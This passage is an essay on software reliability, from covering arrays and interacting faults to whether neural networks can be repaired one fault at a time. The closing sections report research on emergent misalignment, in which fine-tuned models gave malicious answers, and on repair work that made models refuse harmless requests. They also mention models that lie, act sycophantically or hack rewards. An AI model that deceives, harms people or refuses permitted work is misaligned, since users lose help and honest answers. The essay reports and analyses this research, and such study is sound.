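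Kuhn and colleagues divide the 14 deadlocks by the 31 million possible configurations and get less than one in two million. But those 14 deadlocks occurred among the 752 configurations in the array, and nobody tested the rest. About 1.6 percent of the random tests ended in deadlock. If those tests sampled all configurations evenly, nearly half a million configurations would deadlock.

Covering arrays looked much better in a trial on a subway control system. A company had spent two months testing four software packages and found seven bugs with 438 tests. Graduate students at the University of Texas at Dallas then spent two weeks on combinatorial testing and found 22 bugs with 296 tests, though they missed one of the company's seven. The students may have found more partly because they were new to the software and modelled the inputs more carefully. A third group running random tests on the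 same factors and values would have shown how much the arrays themselves contributed.

### How much better than random tests

There is a mathematical reason why random tests come so close. A t-way covering array has at least v^t tests. If one combination of t values triggers a fault, the chance that v^t random tests all miss it is:

(1 − 1/v^t)^(v^t)

The chance that a random set as large as the array misses the fault is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent, so the set has at least a 63 percent chance of finding it.

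As the number of factors grows, a set of random tests the same size as the array becomes more likely to find a fault, because the array gets larger while each random test remains just as likely to contain the combination that triggers the fault. With three switches, an array covering all triples needs all eight settings, and eight random tests have a 66 percent chance of finding a three-way fault. With 34 switches, the array needs 33 tests, and 33 random tests have a 98.8 percent chance. Arcuri and Briand published a formal analysis of such probabilities in 2012.

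*Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing for detecting interaction triggered failures* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared the three methods experimentally. When the faults involved the same number of parameters as the combinations the array covered, the methods normally differed by only 10 to 30 percent in how well they hit the failure-causing combinations. Adaptive random testing, in which each test is chosen to differ as much as possible from earlier ones, could improve greatly on plain random testing, depending on the implementation.

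The case for covering arrays is stronger if the tester wants to rule out every combination. The 33 random tests of the switches would miss about 580 of the 47,872 three-way combinations on average. Most programs with one three-way fault would still fail at least one of these tests, but if all the tests passed, the tester would have to measure their coverage to know which combinations were safe. A three-way covering array is built to include every such combination, so a tester who has a tool to generate one has little reason to prefer random values for the same factors.

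### Whether higher orders find more faults

In *Efficiency and Early Fault Detection with Lower and Higher Strength Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Petke, Cohen and colleagues (2013) challenged the belief that arrays covering combinations of more than two settings were impractical to build. They used several versions of five command-line programs, with faults that other researchers had deliberately inserted. Rules about which settings could occur together made the arrays much smaller, and their tool could build an array covering all combinations of five settings in six minutes on average.

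Pairwise tests found between 92 and 100 percent of the faults, depending on the program. Three-way tests found all the faults in four of the programs and 94 percent in the fifth. Four-way tests found every fault that the programs' full test suites could find. The average gain from pairwise to four-way or five-way tests was 4.2 percentage points. By my count, using the smallest arrays reported, four-way coverage took 893 tests across the five programs, compared with 152 for pairwise coverage.

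Some of this gain may come from running more tests. When Petke and colleagues compared arrays after the same number of tests, higher-order arrays did not consistently do better. In these programs, pairwise arrays also happened to cover at least about 60 percent of the five-way combinations that the rules allowed.

Qin and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. They generated hundreds of thousands of test sets for eight open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, and compared several measures that a tester can calculate without running the program. Simple t-way coverage was the best predictor overall, and it worked best for triples. Pairwise coverage often reaches 100 percent too soon to distinguish good test sets from better ones, while small test sets cover only a tiny fraction of the larger combinations.

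On average, three-way coverage accounted for about 59 percent of the variation in the number of faults found, but the figure ranged from almost zero to 95 percent across the test scenarios. With all the factors included and purely random tests, it was 89 percent for the text editor sed but only 25 percent for the build tool make. Three-way coverage may therefore predict the number of faults found well for one program but poorly for another.

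The test sets contained between 2 and 50 tests, and Qin and colleagues describe no adjustment for size. A larger set has higher coverage and finds more faults even if coverage itself makes no difference, so the correlation probably overstates the value of coverage. Comparing sets of the same size would have been more informative. For three of the programs, each known fault had a list of value combinations, and a test detected the fault if it contained one of them, which builds part of the relationship between coverage and fault detection into the data.

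Qin and colleagues also conclude that coverage at a single order usually predicts better than a measure that combines several orders. Their results don't clearly support this. The combined measure accounted for about 60 percent of the variation, slightly more than single-order coverage did, and it did worse only on their second measure of correlation. But the combined measure's figures are identical, row by row, in the two tables, which looks like a copying error.

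These test sets were all random or adaptive random, not covering arrays. The study therefore concerns coverage as a measurement and does not show how well a covering array would have done.

### What a passed test set establishes

If a program passes every test in a t-way covering array, the tester can rule out any fault triggered by a combination of t or fewer of the tested values. This holds only if the tests would have revealed the failure and the program's behaviour depends on nothing except the values in each test. Pairwise testing often disappoints because one of these conditions is false, and increasing t does not necessarily help.

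The easiest mistake to make is in choosing the values. Kuhn and colleagues suggest testing seven properties of the input for the find-and-replace function with the flaw in single-character replacements, such as the length of the search text and the number of quotation marks in it. The values of these properties have 2,592 combinations, but 19 tests cover every pair of values. The tests can find the flaw because the model treats "one character" as a separate length. If the tester had used only "short" and "long", the array could have covered every pair and still missed the flaw, because a five-character word also counts as short.

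NIST recommends checking which branches of the code the tests reach. Suppose a branch runs only when A and B are both true, which is one of their four combinations. Tests that cover more than three quarters of these combinations must reach the branch. In general, tests reach every branch if the share of combinations they cover and the smallest share that triggers any branch add up to more than one. A complete covering array always meets this condition, so if it leaves branches unreached, the tester has probably left out a factor or value. Even reaching every branch doesn't prove that the values are right, because a wrong comparison may cause a failure only at the exact limit.

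A combination can also appear in a test without having any effect. Suppose a test of an online shop includes an expired card, a foreign address and a discount code. The shop correctly rejects the card, so the test passes, but the program may never have processed the address or the code. Testers can avoid this by trying invalid values separately.

Covering arrays reduce the number of answers that someone has to check, from 17 billion to 85 in the switch example, but they don't make a plausible wrong answer easier to notice.

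Ordinary covering arrays also ignore the order of events. A system might work with the satellite link and GPS both connected, but fail if the GPS was connected first. Kuhn and colleagues describe sequence covering arrays for this problem. Six devices can be connected in 720 orders, but ten tests cover every order of any three devices, with other connections allowed in between. Two tests cover both orders of every pair, because the second test can reverse the first. These arrays do not vary the time between events, or reveal a fault like the one in the recalled pump, which appeared only after 31 days.

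Even after tests rule out faults up to order t, faults that need more than t conditions may remain. NIST calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason". The description depends on the interaction rule holding for the program in question. In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn and colleagues suggest using a test set's coverage at each order and the likely mix of faults to estimate the share of faults it can detect. As an example, they assume that 60 percent of faults need one condition, 25 percent need two, 10 percent need three and 5 percent need four. A pairwise array that also covered 80 percent of triples and half of all four-way combinations would find about 95.5 percent of the faults. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true mix for a new program.

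Even a good estimate of this kind is not a failure rate, because the tests in a covering array do not follow the operational profile. The panel of 34 switches could pass all 85 four-way tests and still have a fault that appears only when five switches are in particular positions. If operators used that combination every morning, the panel would fail daily.

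## When faults in conventional software are not independent

A fault that appears only when five switches are in particular positions is still one fault, and one repair removes it. Two separate faults can affect each other, even if each needs only a single condition to appear. One can hide the failures of the other, or the two together can cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Interaction order does not measure these effects because it counts input values and settings, not faults.

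Reliability-growth models assume that removing one fault does not affect the others, that each repair removes its fault without introducing new ones, and that the way the software is used stays the same. Programmers and users regularly violate all three assumptions, though some violations affect long-term predictions less than expected.

### Faults that hide other faults

Suppose a delivery company wants to refuse parcels over 30 kilograms and charge 5 euros extra for those over 25. Its program contains two mistakes:

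```
if weight > 20:            # should be 30
    refuse(parcel)
elif weight > 25:
    price = price - 5      # should be + 5
```

Any parcel over 25 kilograms is also over 20, so the program refuses it and never reaches the last line. If 1 percent of parcels weigh between 20 and 25 kilograms and 0.5 percent weigh between 25 and 30, the program wrongly refuses 1.5 percent of parcels. When a programmer corrects the limit, these refusals stop, but the pricing fault, which had caused no failures before, now makes the program undercharge for 0.5 percent of parcels.

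This makes the usual survival formula too optimistic. Suppose the company ran 10,000 tests before the repair and 100 after it. By the formula, a fault that affects one parcel in 200 is almost certainly gone. But only the last 100 tests could have revealed the pricing fault, so its chance of surviving is about 61 percent.

The program's overall failure rate still falls in this example. But a correct repair can raise the rate if two faults cancel each other out. For example, if a temperature reading is 5 degrees too low and the alarm limit is also 5 degrees too low, the alarm goes off at the right temperature. Correcting only the reading makes the alarm go off too early.

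Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, calculate how often one fault should cancel another. They consider a faulty routine that passes a wrong value to a second faulty routine. If the second routine has m possible inputs and n possible results, there are n^m ways it could behave. In n^(m−1) of these, it turns that particular wrong value into the correct result. If all ways are equally likely, the chance of cancellation is:

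n^(m−1) / n^m = 1/n

Cancellation would be extremely rare with a million possible results, but it would happen half the time with an alarm that is either on or off. Real mistakes, however, are not equally likely. A programmer writing a sorting routine may get a detail wrong but is unlikely to write a random shuffle instead. Gopinath and colleagues argue that cancellation should still be uncommon, but they rely on an experiment to check this.

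Their calculation also requires that the two faults can be separated into different routines, which is not always possible. A routine that exchanges two values might assign "y, x" to "x, y". One typing mistake turns "y, x" into "x, x", another turns it into "y, y", and both together give "x, y", which leaves the values unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues treat such a combination as a new fault because its behaviour cannot be predicted from that of either mistake alone.

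The experiment used 25 projects from Apache Commons, a collection of open-source libraries. The researchers undid past changes to the code one at a time and kept the cases where at least one test failed. Then they combined these faults in 1,126 random pairs. About 99.9 percent of the tests that failed with one of the faults alone also failed with both present. In the mathematics library, they combined up to 64 faults. With 64 faults, an average of about 220 tests failed when the faults were tested separately, and only three of those passed when all the faults were present. About two tests failed only when the faults were combined.

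One library, beanutils, was very different from the others. Its average number of failing tests dropped from 4.8 for the separate faults to 1.6 for the pairs. It had only five usable faults, and so at most ten pairs, which means one unusual fault could explain the result.

The high percentages do not rule out the problem in the parcel program. A test with a 27-kilogram parcel fails with either mistake alone or with both, so this measure counts neither mistake as hidden. But when both are present, the tester sees only a refused parcel and learns nothing about the price. Many random pairs probably also involved unrelated parts of a library, where the faults could not affect each other. And since Gopinath and colleagues kept only faults that existing tests could find, their results are better evidence about known faults than about the ones that remain after testing.

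### Repairs that add faults

The simplest way to allow for bad repairs is to assume that each one adds α new faults on average. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the failure rate is φ(N − m) after m expected failures and repairs. With bad repairs it becomes φ(N + αm − m), and the expected number of failures by time t is:

m(t) = N/(1 − α) × (1 − e^(−(1−α)φt))

If a program starts with 100 faults and α is 0.1, testers can expect about 111 failures in total, and the failure rate falls 10 percent more slowly than with perfect repairs. But a program with 111 faults, perfect repairs and a rate of 0.9φ per fault would produce the same curve. Testers therefore cannot tell from the failure times whether programmers are making bad repairs or the program started with more faults.

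More elaborate models have the same difficulty. Pradhan, Kumar and Kumar (2025), in *Multi release software reliability modelling incorporating fault generation in detection process*, distinguish p faults left over from an earlier release from q faults in the new one. Their equation for the number of faults found, m, is:

dm/dt = b(t) × (p − m) × (q + αm − m)

Here b(t) is a detection rate that rises as testers learn. The number of faults corrected is m multiplied by a "fault dependency function", which rises towards 1 as programmers catch up with the testers. Despite its name, this function describes a backlog of repairs, not the effect of one fault on another. The equation also multiplies the two groups of faults together, which is odd because if either bracket reaches zero, testers stop finding faults even if the other group still has some.

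Pradhan and colleagues compared this model with eight older ones on two data sets, each recording the faults found and corrected over 17 weeks. Their model had the smallest average squared error on both, with 18.7 against 23.0 for the best older model on the first set and 3.05 against 3.14 on the second. It has eight parameters, compared with six for the best older model. It also uses a date when the correction pattern changes, which they chose by looking at the same data.

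They also calculated the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. On the second data set, the older model scored 31.5 and theirs scored 35.0. On the first, they report 65.3 for the older model and 64.9 for their own, but putting their published error into their formula gives 65.8 for their own, so the older model seems to have scored better there too.

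All these comparisons measure how well the models fit the data. Pradhan and colleagues estimated the parameters from all 17 weeks and then calculated the errors for the same weeks. To test prediction, they could have fitted the models to the first ten weeks and forecast the rest. Their fitted curve for the second data set levels off at about 51 faults, although the testers had already found 54, which gives some reason to doubt that it would predict well.

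The estimates of α are even less convincing. Four of the nine models allow for repairs that introduce new faults, and for the first data set their estimates of α are 0.001, 0.08, 0.89 and 0.97. These range from one new fault for every 1,000 found to almost one for every fault found. The parameter seems to help the curves fit the data, and one can't treat it as a measurement of how often repairs introduce faults.

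*RESID* (Chakraborty, 2011) records which block of code caused each failure. A block starts with a probability p of being faulty, and after k repairs the probability is p × α^k, where a higher α means less effective repairs. If p is 0.2 and α is 0.9, a block still has a 12 percent chance of being faulty after five repairs. The method estimates p, but the user must supply α. Chakraborty tested it on simulated programs whose faults followed the same rule, so the good results show that the estimation works when the model is true.

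To estimate the rate of faulty repairs, someone has to trace each new failure to the change that caused it. Bishop and Bloomfield identified only one faulty repair in the PODS data, which is not enough for an estimate.

### When people use the program differently

The toy program with two branches showed how a shift in use can make old test results less relevant. Bishop calculates the effect for a whole program by comparing how often each block of code runs before and after the change:

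S = the sum of (L(j)/L) × (q′(j)/q(j)) over every block j

L(j) is the number of lines in block j, L is the total number of lines, and q(j) and q′(j) are the block's execution rates in testing and in later use. S is the factor by which the upper limit on the failure rate changes. A block that rarely ran in testing can account for most of the sum, because its term is divided by a small q(j).

Bishop applied the formula to a program from PODS that calculates a nuclear reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut it down. He ran the program 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input. The table gives S for each combination of testing and later use.

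| Inputs in testing | Later: all values equally likely | Later: extreme values more likely | Later: central values more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Extreme values more likely | 3.2 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Central values more likely | 115 | 346 | 1.0 |

Much of this program checks for readings near the ends of their range. Tests with mostly central values rarely ran those checks, and they never ran six of the 140 reachable blocks of code.

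The program had 12 known faults, so the N/(et) limit after 10,000 tests is about one failure in 2,300 runs. If the tests used mostly central values and all values then become equally likely, the limit for the same code and number of tests rises to about one failure in 20 runs. If extreme values become more likely instead, it rises to about one in seven.

These figures are upper limits, and the true failure rate could be much lower. Bishop also measured how often each of the 12 faults caused a failure under each kind of input and calculated the expected effect of repairing them. When he switched the inputs from central values to equally likely ones, the failure rate rose greatly but stayed below the new limit. For PREPRO, the antenna program, the formula gave a much smaller change. One switch raised the limit 3.8-fold, and the opposite switch raised it by 10 percent, though the failure rate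 calculated from the known faults fell in that second case.

Testing with slightly more extreme values than normal gave the best protection for the reactor program. However the program was later used, the limit could rise by a factor of at most 5, compared with 6.6 after testing with equally likely values and 1,059 after testing with central ones. This supports the debug tester's habit of trying extreme values, at least when nobody is sure how customers will use the program.

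A similar problem affects programs that pass every test. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) considers a protection system that has passed 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency. If the five kinds occur in the same proportions in real use as in the tests, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the system fails in no more than about one in 1,000 emergencies.

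But only six of the 3,000 tests covered the rarest kind of emergency. A system that failed on 39 percent of such emergencies would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all six tests. If this kind turns out to make up 10.2 percent of emergencies instead of 0.2 percent, the 95 percent limit on the failure rate rises to 4 percent.

Running 300 more tests of the rare emergency reduces the increase from about 40-fold to just over twofold. With 300 more tests of every kind, or 1,500 in total, the original limit holds even if the share of any kind rises by up to ten percentage points. Engineers can therefore protect against this uncertainty with fairly little extra testing when a system has few and well-defined kinds of input. This is much harder for a program whose users may invent new ways of using it.

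### Separately written programs that fail together

Another way to cope with remaining faults is to run several versions of a program and use the majority output. This approach, called N-version programming, dates from 1978. The hope is that if three teams write the versions separately, their mistakes will affect different inputs, so at least two versions will be right on any given input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 versions of a program, written to the same requirements, would fail independently. Jack Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, reports that each version went through one million automated tests, and that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level but limited this conclusion to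 the problem in their experiment.

Programmers who do not copy from each other can still write versions that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs may be harder to handle correctly. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult, that each version has a 10 percent chance of failing on any difficult input, and that no version fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on one in 10,000, because both fail only on inputs from the same difficult 1 percent.

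More generally, if θ is the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input, the chance that two versions both fail is:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers worked in complete isolation. This explanation fits the experiment well, but unclear requirements could also lead several programmers to make the same mistake.

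Voting can still help. In the example, a single version gets 100 inputs in 100,000 wrong, while a vote among three versions gets 28 wrong. If the versions failed independently, the vote would get only about 0.3 wrong. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that it had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

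A small experiment cannot show that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail, because rare joint failures take as long to rule out as any other rare failures. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for such systems, and that other arguments for it are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

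Testing by comparing versions, as in PODS, cannot reveal mistakes that the versions share. The longer such testing continues, the more the remaining faults will tend to be shared ones, which voting does not protect against.

Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again because language models make programs much cheaper to write. But if the same model writes every version, the versions may well share mistakes.

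### How well the long-term limit holds up

Bishop and Bloomfield derived their N/(et) limit from the same three assumptions as the other models, but they argue that it should remain roughly correct over long periods even if the assumptions fail. Consider a program with several modes of use, such as daily bookkeeping and an annual tax return. Whenever users enter a new mode, they may encounter faults that earlier use could not reveal, and the failure rate jumps. The limit therefore looks like the teeth of a saw. But if the program has four modes with equal numbers of faults and spends 250 hours in each, the limit for each mode is:

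(N/4) / (e × 250) = N / (e × 1,000)

This is the same as for 1,000 hours in a single mode.

A bad repair also has a temporary effect. If a repair at time c adds a new fault, that fault can contribute at most 1/(e(t − c)) to the expected failure rate at a later time t. Suppose a program starts with 15 faults and a repair at 900 hours replaces one of them with a new fault. At 1,000 hours the new fault has been in the program for only 100 hours, and the limit on the whole program's expected failure rate is 60 percent higher than it would otherwise be. At 10,000 hours the difference is less than 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to a fault that was hidden until time c, such as the pricing fault in the parcel program, as long as N includes it.

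Slow diagnosis has a lasting effect. If programmers need d failures to identify each fault, Bishop and Bloomfield replace the survival probability e^(−λt) with e^(−λt/d). The largest contribution of a single fault is then d times as high, and the limit becomes:

λ(t) ≤ Nd/(et)

With 15 faults and 1,000 hours of testing, the maximum failure rate is one in about 180 hours if programmers repair each fault immediately, and one in 36 hours if d is 5. The formula assumes that programmers have a 1 in d chance of finding the fault after each failure. If they always need exactly five failures to find it, the maximum failure rate is about 38 percent higher.

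The argument depends on disturbances, such as software updates, becoming old. Suppose a company updates a program every month, the program runs continuously, and each update adds one fault. After the first month, the new fault can cause at most one failure in about 2,000 hours. After two years, the 24 added faults can together cause up to one failure in about 525 hours. The maximum failure rate from each fault falls with time, but the combined maximum rises because the company keeps adding faults.

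After a permanent change in use, earlier testing time also stops counting towards the limit. The program still has no more than N faults, so once the new use has continued unchanged for a time u, the limit on the failure rate is N/(eu). The formula therefore guarantees nothing immediately after the change, and a program with 10,000 hours of testing may need another 10,000 hours of the new use to regain the same guarantee. Bishop's scaling formula can give a limit sooner, but only if somebody knows how often each block of code will run.

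Bishop and Bloomfield expect their assumptions to hold best for simple, mass-produced software, where faults are easy to diagnose and differences in how customers use the software average out. They acknowledge that the limit can be too optimistic when the way the software is used changes. If nobody ever recognises a fault's effects as failures, d is infinite, and further testing never lowers that fault's failure rate.

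## Whether learned systems can be repaired one fault at a time

A product built on a neural network contains a lot of ordinary software. A transcription service, for example, needs code to accept recordings, take payments and store the text, while the network only turns sound into words. Programmers can repair the payment code as they would in any other program, but if the network mishears Scottish accents, they have to change its weights.

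### Faults in the code around a model

Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, studied a sample of 386 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source systems. They decided that 158 did not describe real bugs. Of the rest, 109 bugs affected a machine-learning component and 119 did not.

Most of the 109 faults look like familiar programming mistakes, and about half made the program crash. The researchers' first list of causes did not fit 72.5 percent of the faults, so they sorted those using a second list. The most common causes on that list were logic errors, at 37 percent, and configuration errors, at 19 percent. A programmer can find such mistakes at a particular place in the code, so the reliability-growth models should apply to them about as well as they do to faults in other software.

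Fixing bugs in the machine-learning components took more commits (separately saved changes), more changed lines and more people than fixing other bugs. If some of the extra commits corrected failed first attempts, the assumption that repairs are perfect is slightly less accurate for these bugs than for others. But Morovati and colleagues left out problems nobody could reproduce and reports developers closed without a fix, so their sample provides little evidence about faults that resist repair. The proportion of machine-learning bugs among the real bugs also depended on the projects, at 72 percent in systems built with PyTorch and 15 percent in those built with Keras.

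Logic errors in code that trains a model can produce wrong gradients, the quantities that determine how training adjusts each weight. Correcting the calculation removes one fault from the code, but the developers then have to retrain the model, and the new weights may change its answer to any input. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write in *Machine Learning Testing* that low accuracy typically results from a combination of the data, the training program and the underlying software library, and that such a system is hard to divide into units that testers can check separately.

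### What counts as one fault

Suppose an airline's chatbot gives wrong answers to a million different questions. An engineer could count each wrong answer as a fault. An analyst might sort the questions into 50 topics, such as baggage fees for infants, and a researcher who studies the network's internal calculations might trace all the wrong answers to three causes. The table gives Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, N/(et), for each count N after t = 10,000 tests with repair.

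| One fault is | N | Highest expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer to one question | 1,000,000 | no useful limit |
| a topic | 50 | 1 in 544 questions |
| an internal cause | 3 | 1 in 9,100 questions |

If each of the million answers counts as a separate fault, the formula gives 37 failures per question, which is impossible. The chatbot is the same in every row, but counting fewer faults gives a better limit. That limit holds only if a single repair removes everything the engineer counted as one fault. If developers need 20 failures on average to fix a whole topic, the limit for 50 topics rises to one failure in 27 questions.

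For almost any set of failures, some change cures those failures and no others, so the "failure region" of Frankl and colleagues does not establish whether learned systems can be repaired one fault at a time. A programmer can put a filter in front of the chatbot that recognises one question and returns a stored answer. This cures exactly one failure, so each question the chatbot gets wrong is a failure region, and so is any collection of such questions. Programmers could patch ordinary code in the same way, but they can usually see a natural repair in the code.

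Grouping inputs by what they have in common is also partly subjective. For example, a language model may lie under pressure from a user for different reasons than it lies when a user tells it to. A tester might count both as one fault, "deception", but training that removes one may leave the other.

### Why a weight update is not local

When a programmer changes an instruction inside a branch, runs that never reach the branch stay the same, unless the change affects something those runs also use. In a neural network, most weights help to produce most outputs, so changing the weights to correct one output can also change others.

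A basic training step on an example x changes the weights w as follows:

w′ = w − η∇L(x)

L(x) measures how bad the answer to x is, ∇L(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η sets the size of the step. If f(z) is the network's score for some other input z, the step changes that score by approximately:

−η ∇f(z) · ∇L(x)

To a first approximation, the score for z stays the same only if the two gradients are perpendicular. For a repair to be strictly local, this must hold for every input that the model already handles correctly.

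A spam filter with two weights shows how fixing one fault can cause another. The filter gives an email 1 point per link, subtracts 4 points if the sender is known, and blocks anything above 2.5 points. A spam message with five links from a friend's hacked account scores 1 and gets through. The developers raise the weight to 1.5 points per link, so the message scores 3.5 and the filter blocks it. But a genuine email with two links from a stranger, which used to score 2, now scores 3, so the filter blocks that too.

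Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for this kind of overlap in language models by comparing their activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes an input) before and after training on a narrow task. The changes on the training questions had moderate to high overlap with the changes on unrelated test questions.

### Negative flips

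The stranger's email is a negative flip, an input that a model handled correctly before an update and handles wrongly after it. Accuracy alone does not reveal how many there are, because:

new error rate = old error rate − share newly right + share newly wrong

Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent on 10,000 images. It might have corrected 200 errors and introduced none, or corrected 500 and introduced 300. In the second case, 300 of the 800 errors left after the update are new, but a growth model fitted to the totals would show 200 repairs and 800 old errors that had survived.

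Counting the faults that an update fixes or introduces takes more care with language models because their output is often partly random. If a model fails each question of a certain kind 10 percent of the time and developers sample one answer before an update and one after, 9 percent of the questions will go from right to wrong and another 9 percent from wrong to right, even if the update changed nothing. Developers have to sample several answers to each question to find out whether its failure rate has changed.

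Developers may try to limit the damage by editing a model, which means changing selected weights or activations to alter a single fact or behaviour. An edit can be too broad or too narrow. If a company moves its head office from Berlin to Munich, the edited model should also change its answer about the airport nearest the head office, but not its answers about other companies in Berlin. A test that checks only the head office's address would miss either mistake.

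### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a much larger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers expressed a wish to harm people. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave malicious answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

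*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as educational material, so the code was not the whole cause. A later study by Dickson found some misalignment even with the educational framing, so this control may be weaker evidence than it first appeared.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and they did so in every subject. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

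Other replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure or insecure code, then had each open model complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others did so in one run. Dickson's study of smaller open models found misalignment rates well under 1 percent.

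Size may matter less with other training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with financial advice in a 14-billion-parameter model. They saw no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, because the model had mainly become worse at answering harmless questions. Developers who repeated only the tests that use harmful requests would have missed the damage.

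These experiments show how far the effects of an update can reach, but not how often ordinary repairs go wrong, because nobody repairs a model by training it on bad financial advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a milder result for ordinary updates. Rim and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in one common type of model.

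The same experiments provide the best evidence on how many internal causes a failure has. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active and added each one to the original model's activations. Ten controlled misalignment especially strongly. Adding one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it in the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent, and adjusting single features brought misaligned models back to near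 their original rates.

Many wrong answers can therefore share one cause, but other results suggest that a model's failures can have more than one. After the training on financial advice, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on an honesty test had fallen from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. When the researchers pushed its activations in a direction associated with honesty, the score rose to 79.4 percent, but the misaligned share of its answers fell only from 40.7 to 24.2 percent. A second version of the method reduced that share to 20.8 percent. The same training run had caused some failures that this correction more than repaired and others that it at best halved.

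### Repairs that remove many failures at once

Shared causes can also help developers, because one update may remove thousands of failures that nobody has seen. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most thorough test of this. The version on Anthropic's blog has a more confident title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

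The study covers ten kinds of failure, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open model. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and saw how each trained model scored on three to five benchmarks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The overall score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method got zero if even one benchmark did not improve.

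Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. The leading method for each kind of failure also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the results. The repaired models did better in almost every comparison, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced targeted failures, including sycophancy and political bias.

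These results are hard to explain if every wrong answer is a separate fault, because a few thousand training examples could not have covered each case in the unseen benchmark and the Petri conversations.

The repairs had side effects, although Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed general ability, which they measured with tests of academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. The score for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. On 200 test prompts, that is a net loss of 19 to 24 correct responses, and so at least that many negative flips. The mathematics score fell by 10 points after the repair for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and by 5 points after the repair for social bias.

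Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the capability check could not establish that. It rejected a method only if the uncertainty ranges before and after training did not overlap, which for this test required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot certify that ability is unchanged. Scores fell after all ten repairs. If they were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. The true probability is higher because the ten repairs used only five original models, but chance is still a poor explanation.

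Because every model answered the same 200 prompts, comparing results prompt by prompt would have been a more sensitive check. If 30 prompts went from right to wrong and only 6 went from wrong to right, the score would fall by 12 points and could still pass the check that was used, even though a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

In two further experiments, agents spent a week repairing ten kinds of failure at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Among the trained versions that received a score, 116 of 340 improved on all ten kinds for the smaller model, and 141 of 227 did for the larger. The failures sometimes traded off against each other. For example, 135 versions of the smaller model became more willing to help with harmful tasks, though the increase was rarely statistically significant.

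The main side effect was excessive refusal. Of the 73 rejected versions of the smaller model, 69 refused harmless requests too often. The best of these had an overall safety score of 48, compared with 22 for the best version that passed every check. A model that refuses more will make fewer harmful statements, but each refusal of a reasonable request is a new failure for the user.

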